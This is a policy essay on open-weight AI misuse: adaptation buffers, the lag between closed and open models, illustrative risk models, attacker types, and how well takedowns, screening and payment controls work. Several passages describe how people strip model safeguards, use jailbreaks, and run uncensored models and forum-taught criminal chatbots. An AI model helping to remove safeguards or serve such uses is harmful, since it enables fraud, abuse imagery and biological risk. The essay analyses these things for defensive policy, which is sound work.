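Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm to be expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They compare this to climate policy, where governments can cut emissions but can also prepare for a warmer climate. Adaptation can happen at three points:

- *Avoidance* makes a harmful use more difficult or more costly to attempt. Screening DNA orders does this by keeping materials from the attacker.
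- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. A software patch is an example.
- *Remedy* limits the damage after the attempt has succeeded, as when a hospital has backup power during an attack on the electricity grid.

Pedestrian deaths in the UK rose as cars spread and later fell, partly because people became more careful and partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Bernardi and colleagues use this example to argue that societies usually adapt to a new technology but do better when someone plans for it. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society assesses the risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

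The cycle can be very slow. Countries took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues expect AI to be harder in some ways, because it changes faster and the path from a model to a harm is often indirect. The people who know about a risk may not be able to act on it, and some responses need several countries to cooperate. Open weights make the risks even harder to assess, because the developer can't see how people use the model.

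### Why the largest developers get the first warning

Defenders would adapt sooner if they knew which capabilities were coming. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a few companies are likely to know. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

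As training gets cheaper, more people can afford to reach last year's standard, but the companies that spend the most can also get further with the same money. As long as there is room for improvement, these companies stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Before others get the same capability, a time Pilz and colleagues call a "critical period", they can tell governments what they have found and use their better models to build defences. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this by giving software maintainers early access to their models to search for flaws.

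This argument has some exceptions. Specialised models can be dangerous without being expensive. Training the protein model AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing needed for GPT-3, so a small laboratory might be the first to build a dangerous design tool. The leaders may also reach a point where they can't improve any further at some task, in which case everyone else eventually catches up.

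A better model doesn't always help the defender. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They therefore want governments to watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and to prepare ways to restrict their spread.

Publishing the weights of a leading model immediately ends the critical period for whatever that model can do. Other people don't need to wait for training to get cheaper, because somebody else has already paid for it.

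### Spending the adaptation buffer

In 2025, the policy researcher Toner proposed a strategy based on this head start in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to people who want to prevent the spread of any model that could help terrorists. Toner accepts the danger but thinks their plan would fail, because models with a given level of ability get cheaper to build every year. She compares it to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less and less uranium, so that inspectors began with a few enrichment plants and ended up examining everyone's soil.

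Toner instead proposes using the time before a capability becomes widely available, which she calls the adaptation buffer, to prepare defences. Some of this preparation could use AI, such as new tools for finding software flaws, but much of it doesn't need to. Her examples include stocks of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks and plans for restoring services after a major cyberattack.

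She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of new capabilities, and researchers can get better at predicting which dangerous capabilities will appear soon. If $L$ is the lag before a capability becomes widely available, $w$ is the warning before it first appears and $T$ is the time a defence takes to build, the defence is ready if

$$w + L \geq T.$$

Epoch AI has measured $L$ for AI in general with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The change is small, and the scores are uncertain.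 For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a plausible range of about 148 to 159.

The lag also varies a lot by task. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of assembling furniture from photos. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4 to 7 months. The four-month average predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider both capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for, and say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) for economically valuable work. Even if the average lag hasn't changed, attackers may now get more practical use out of an open-weight model.

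Four months can be enough for a company to patch its own software. It is much too short for most of the rules described so far:

| Defence | Counted from | Counted to | Months | Warning needed with a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK refunds for payment fraud | Final terms, December 2023 | Start, October 2024 | 10 | 6 months |
| US duty to remove intimate images | Signing, May 2025 | Start for platforms, May 2026 | 12 | 8 months |
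| US policy on DNA screening | Order to revise the old rules, May 2025 | Full effect, October 2027 | 29 | 25 months |
| EU security duties for makers of digital products | Entry into force, December 2024 | Main duties, December 2027 | 36 | 32 months |

The table leaves out the years of argument before most of these rules, so defenders need more warning than it shows. But none of the rules was a response to a single new model, and a rule already in force also helps against later models. Governments could therefore start on the slowest defences long before anyone knows which model will make them necessary. A four-month lag is mainly useful for the last steps, such as updating screening software or warning banks about a new kind of fraud.

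The buffer also helps only if defenders use it. In 2025, Toner thought it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The US government then took 18 months to replace its DNA screening rules. The delay may have done little harm, since the novices tested that year got no clear advantage from language models. But nobody knew this in advance, and the government would probably have been just as slow if the models had helped.

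In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues want specialists in each threatened field to lead the preparation with AI safety institutes. The specialists would tell the institutes what to test for and get early notice of new capabilities in return. They point to the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, which already has a scientific board that reviews new technologies. This arrangement would give defenders more warning, but somebody would still have to pay for the defences.

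### A race between two rates

A simple model, which is only illustrative, shows how the outcome depends on the two speeds. Suppose danger is usable capability multiplied by the share of targets still exposed. If capability doubles every $c$ months and exposure halves every $h$ months, danger after $t$ months is

$$D(t) = D_0 \times 2^{t/c} \times 2^{-t/h}.$$

Danger falls if the halving time of exposure, $h$, is shorter than the doubling time of capability, $c$, and rises if it is longer. If capability doubles every year and exposure halves every nine months, danger falls by about 21% in the first year. If exposure halves only every 18 months, danger rises by about 26%. After three years, danger has halved in the first case and doubled in the second.

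In the model, defenders also achieve little in the four months between a capability's first appearance and the arrival of the open-weight model. If they start on the first day and exposure halves every nine months, 73% of the targets are still exposed when the four months end. If exposure halves every 18 months, 86% are still exposed.

Two changes make the model more realistic. Exposure can't fall below a certain share, because some targets, such as routers that nobody updates, never get safer. The capability of a single old weights file must also grow more slowly eventually, because better prompts and software can improve it only so much. The table gives danger as a percentage of its starting level, with capability doubling every year unless stated otherwise.

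| Assumptions | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure halves every 9 months | 79% | 63% | 50% |
| Exposure halves every 18 months | 126% | 159% | 200% |
| Halves every 9 months, but a tenth of targets never improve | 91% | 97% | 125% |
| The same, but capability stops growing after two years | 91% | 97% | 63% |

In the third row, defenders seem to be winning for two years because they protect the easy targets first. After that, most of the remaining exposure is in targets they can't protect, and danger rises above its starting level as the attacker's model keeps improving. In the last row, the attacker's model has stopped improving, so danger falls sharply in the third year.

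The last row better describes a single released file. Time should eventually favour the defender against that file, at least where most targets can be made safer. But a weight holder can replace his file whenever somebody publishes a better one, which brings him back to the third row. Defenders get newer models too, so they may also protect targets faster. Tse and colleagues write that net risk depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than open-weight models and attackers' access to them. They add that small increases in risk from one release to the next can build up even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

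The model's yearly doubling is an assumption, because nobody has a unit for usable capability. Protected targets may also become vulnerable again, since a stronger AI model may get past a defence that stopped a weaker one. An average is also a poor guide to a rare catastrophe. If a single successful attack could start a pandemic, a danger that falls by a fifth each year would still be serious for several years.

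Human biology changes more slowly than any other target. Defenders can't update people's immune systems in four months, and they can't vaccinate anyone until a vaccine has been developed. They can still protect people indirectly, with masks, clean indoor air, early detection and tighter control of the materials an attacker needs. Toner's list for biosecurity consists mostly of measures like these, along with vaccines that work against many strains. She concedes that the buffer could be too short, and that a new technique might suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking. In that case there would be no lag, because attackers would already have the weights on their computers.

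The date of a release therefore matters as well as the model's abilities. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be too dangerous for one society and acceptable for another that is better prepared. It can also be too dangerous for a society now and acceptable once that society has had time to prepare. In the faster example, a developer that waited nine months before publishing its weights would halve the share of targets exposed on the first day. The wait would achieve much less if a competitor published an equally capable model in the meantime.

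## Which measures stop a determined adversary?

Time to prepare helps defenders more against some attackers than others. A bank that delays large payments may defeat an amateur fraudster but only inconvenience an experienced gang. How useful the remaining measures are therefore depends on who is trying to misuse a model and how easily they give up.

### Four kinds of actor

Tse and colleagues divide the people who could use a frontier open-weight model into four groups:

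- *Ordinary users* don't change the weights. They run models with existing software and rely on bypass tools or jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) that other people have published.
- *Skilled developers* have a single server and use public tools for fine-tuning and model editing.
- *Professional teams* can fully fine-tune a model, build agents around it and optimise the whole system.
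- *Well-resourced actors* have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer.

Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between these groups more important than any one group, because ordinary users can run a model after a professional team or a well-resourced actor has removed its safeguards. Removing them may take even less skill than this suggests, since one person can do it to many models with Heretic. An obstacle that stops 999 people in 1,000 from removing a model's safeguards achieves little if the remaining person uploads the modified model where the others can find it.

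The four groups describe skill and resources, but not willingness to break rules. A large company with a developer's budget may still obey a licence because it has assets to lose, while a teenager with no technical skill may ignore every rule. Zhang proposes a more detailed description with six attributes, including money, organisation and how long an attacker is prepared to keep going.

Developers are often vague about which attackers they have in mind. Zhang read the safety policies that twelve of them had published by April 2026 and found that many use labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. One exception is Magic, which describes a malicious programmer at student level with three months and $1 million of computing. A RAND report on the theft of model weights describes a "professional opportunistic" attacker with far fewer resources, one person with a few weeks and up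 to $10,000. That $10,000 would rent Hyperstack's 32 chips, enough to run Kimi K3, for about six and a half days. DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose weights anyone can download, have mostly not said which attackers they worry about.

### Whose cooperation a measure needs

Critics often complain that measures taken after release bind only people who would have complied anyway. To test this, the table shows whose cooperation each measure needs. The last three columns give a rough judgement of how much each measure hinders someone willing to break rules.

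| Measure | Whose cooperation it needs | Ordinary users | Skilled developers | Professional teams and well-resourced actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | The actor's | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly |
| Refusals and filters supplied with the model | The actor's | Somewhat | Hardly | Hardly |
| Removal by a model hub | The hub's | Somewhat | Hardly | Hardly |
| Filters and customer checks by a hosting company | The host's | Somewhat | Somewhat | Hardly |
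| Cost of running the largest models | Nobody's | A lot, unless someone sells access | Somewhat | Hardly |
| Removal of fake accounts | The platform's | A lot | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Payment delays and call-backs | The bank's or the payer's | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Screening of DNA orders | The supplier's | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| A patch, once installed | Nobody's | Completely, for that flaw | Completely, for that flaw | Completely, for that flaw |

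Licences don't stop a determined adversary, and a model's refusals stop him only until he finds a copy of the model with them removed. Measures that rely on an intermediary can work without his cooperation. For example, a bank can delay a fraudster's payment whether or not he agrees. But he can look for a bank with weaker checks, just as a customer turned away by one DNA company can try another.

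These measures depend on the intermediary's compliance, and intermediaries can fail too, as most of the DNA companies did in the influenza exercise. But a government can make a company improve, and it has no comparable power over an anonymous person who has the weights.

Once the owner installs a patch, it works without anyone's further cooperation. Even a skilled, well-funded attacker must then find another flaw or another victim.

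DNA screening and payment controls also hinder all the groups about equally. The groups differ mainly in their skill with AI models, and that skill doesn't help them convince a DNA company that a fictitious laboratory exists. Money can help, for example by paying for a more convincing front company.

### Who misuses open models

Much of what outsiders know about the users of stripped models comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with about 1,200 models they knew to be uncensored, meaning without effective safeguards. They then mapped how 17,104 language models on Hugging Face descended from one another and which data they were trained on. Using this map, they had a program infer which other models lacked safeguards.

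It identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. On average, uncensored models answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. The uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware. But the total overstates an attacker's options. About three quarters of the models are compressed copies of others, and the most downloaded one, Mistral 7B, is a general-purpose model that never had safeguards to remove.

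Lin and colleagues next looked for services built on these models. They could show that 52 of the 188 web applications they examined, all of which advertised uncensored text, used such a model. Of these 52, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users, charged from $19.99 a month and reportedly hosted prompts for role-play about child sexual abuse.

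The researchers also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users taught newcomers how to build their own alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, and some supplied the code. Ordinary users can therefore draw on other people's skill by following instructions as well as by using ready-made models.

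Licences made little difference to the people running the web services. The services used 98 uncensored models, and their commercial use of 25 of them violated the licences.

Newer evidence, such as the undressing requests that AI Forensics monitored on Hugging Face, also points to a lot of casual, sexual misuse. Some users are more organised, such as the CopyCop propaganda network. But a careful criminal who downloads a model and tells nobody won't appear in a survey of apps and forums, so the evidence covers casual users much better than determined adversaries.

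### What friction achieved against other services

Nobody seems to have measured how crime changes when a hub removes stripped models. The closest evidence comes from campaigns against other illicit online services.

Attack-for-hire sites, or booters, let customers with little technical skill knock a website or a rival gamer offline by flooding the target with traffic. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. Police in several countries seized many of these sites in two waves, and Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the results:

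| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses seized | 49 | 13 |
| Sites that came back | Over half, typically within a day | All, typically within two days |
| Visits | 80–90% lower at the replacement sites than at the originals | 70% lower at the earlier replacements, but back to normal after two weeks |
| Attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer, for at most about six weeks | No clear change |

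Visits fell by much more than attacks did. Two services that accounted for over half of booters' self-reported attacks survived both waves of seizures, and small new ones replaced much of the lost capacity. Attacks also often dip around Christmas, so the seizures may explain only part of the fall in December. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, likewise found only a temporary reduction after the FBI took down 15 booter sites in 2018.

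Many customers were evidently not very careful, since only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a known proxy that hid the visitor's address. Vu and colleagues infer that a "smaller and more committed user base" remained after the first wave, which would help explain why the seizures in May achieved so little.

Even a warning can put off casual customers. In 2017 and 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on adverts telling people who searched for booters (services that launch denial-of-service attacks for a fee) that using one was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

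Website blocking worked better against film piracy when it covered many sites at once. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines three rounds of court orders that made British internet providers block pirate sites. When the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites or got round the block with a VPN. When they blocked 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014, people who had used those sites pirated less, and their use of paid streaming services rose by 7% to 12%.

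The pirated films stayed online throughout. Danaher and colleagues found signs that people gave up because finding and learning to use another site they could trust took too much effort. Heavy users gave up too. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, Smith reports that the heaviest users of the 19 sites increased their clicks on paid streaming sites by 23.6%, against 3.5% for the lightest users. The heaviest users had the most piracy to replace, but their response also suggests that frequent users of an illicit service aren't necessarily determined to keep it.

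Removing models may achieve less than blocking piracy sites, for two reasons. First, pirates could switch to Netflix, but there is no legal substitute for a fake nude of a classmate, though someone who wants an uncensored writing partner may settle for an ordinary chatbot. Second, Smith, Danaher and Telang write in *Website Blocking Revisited* that further blocks may achieve less because the remaining pirates may be more scattered or less willing to pay. An earlier version of the paper (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2018) discloses that the research group receives unrestricted funding from the American film industry's trade association, but states that nobody outside the group had any control over the work.

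If the comparison holds, removing the models from Hugging Face alone would resemble the block on The Pirate Bay. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models on at least one of five other platforms, including 1,670 on ModelScope. Several hubs would have to act together to make the models much harder to find. Two of the smaller platforms, OpenCSG and WiseModel, told the researchers they would use the findings to improve their services.

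The closest parallel to released weights is Cobalt Strike, a program for testing a company's defences. Criminals use pirated copies of older versions in attacks, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. The program's owner, Fortra, can't recall those copies, but since 2023 it has worked with Microsoft, a healthcare security group and police to get the servers running them taken offline. Fortra says the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% in two years. In one operation in 2024, investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries and got 593 taken down.

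Fortra is reporting on its own campaign, and its count leaves out copies that investigators didn't see. Some attackers also changed tools. Recorded Future (2026) still ranked Cobalt Strike first among such tools in 2025 but found that it was losing share to competitors. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) reports that Sliver had overtaken it by the first half of 2026. Darktrace (2024) describes Sliver as a legitimate open-source tool that has become a popular alternative for attackers. Spamhaus also counted 30% fewer servers controlling networks of infected computers, so the campaign may still have had some effect despite Sliver's rise.

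Investigators have a chance of finding an attacker's Cobalt Strike server because it has to communicate with the victims' computers. A model can run on a private machine without a network connection, so takedowns are more promising against companies that sell access to models with their safeguards removed than against people who run their own.

### Why obstacles can't simply be multiplied

Zhang describes the usual picture of layered protection as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice has holes, but a threat has to get through every slice. Layering works best when the holes are in different places.

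Suppose that 40% of the people who want to misuse a model get past a hub's removals, 50% get past a host's checks and 30% get past a bank's controls. If success at one obstacle is unrelated to success at the others, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.06,$$

or 6%. But if the 30% who get past the bank are also among those who get past the hub and the host, all of them get through. The share is then 30%, five times as high, although no single obstacle has become weaker.

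The truth is probably in between. Suppose that 20% of these people are determined and get past everything. To give the same totals for each obstacle, the casual 80% must get past the three obstacles 25%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time. If casual users' chances are independent, the share that gets through is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times (0.25 \times 0.375 \times 0.125) \approx 0.21.$$

More than 95% of the people who get through are now determined. A fourth obstacle that stopped half of the remaining casual users would lower the total only from 20.9% to 20.5%. Much the same happened with the booters. By the second round of seizures, the remaining customers were those the first round had not deterred.

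Determined people can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting past all three obstacles, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.94^{20} \approx 71\%.$$

An obstacle is more useful if a failed attempt has consequences for the adversary. Someone can search for a released model 20 times without risk, but a DNA synthesis company that refuses an order may report the customer.

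Multiplying also makes no sense for obstacles on alternative routes. Someone who can either download a stripped model from a hub or subscribe to a host that runs one only needs to get past the easier of the two.

### Harms that need many people and harms that need one

Determined users who get past a measure matter more for some harms than for others. Suppose 80 casual and 20 determined people want to misuse a model, and a measure stops all of the casual ones but none of the determined ones. If each person would have made one fake nude, the measure prevents 80% of the images, which is a large benefit.

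Now suppose that the same people want to start an epidemic. A casual person has a one-in-10,000 chance of success and a determined one has a one-in-100 chance. These numbers are only illustrative. Without the measure, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9999^{80} \times 0.99^{20} \approx 18.9\%.$$

With the measure in place, the epidemic risk is still 18.2%. The measure stops the same 80 people in both cases, but they accounted for most of the pictures and very little of the epidemic risk.

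Harassment, fake nudes and crude scams are mostly like the first example. Many of the people responsible are ordinary users acting on impulse, so filters on public demos, removals by hubs and even warnings can prevent a good deal of harm. These measures still leave some victims unprotected, because one determined classmate can make a fake nude of a particular girl.

Organised fraud and ransomware fit neither example well. A relatively small number of skilled groups can do a lot of damage, but they attack repeatedly and want to make money. The cost of renting chips won't deter a gang whose attacks pay well, and if the gang loses one tool it can switch to another, as attackers did with Sliver. It has more reason to stop if patches, backups and payment delays keep most of its attacks from making money.

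Obstacles that work by making people give up do little to prevent a biological attack. The most useful measures also hinder a patient, well-funded attacker, such as screening of DNA orders by every supplier he could use. Toner also recommends protective equipment and outbreak monitoring in case he succeeds. Deterring casual people can still help indirectly, because if fewer of them place suspicious orders out of curiosity, reviewers have more time to investigate the other flagged orders.
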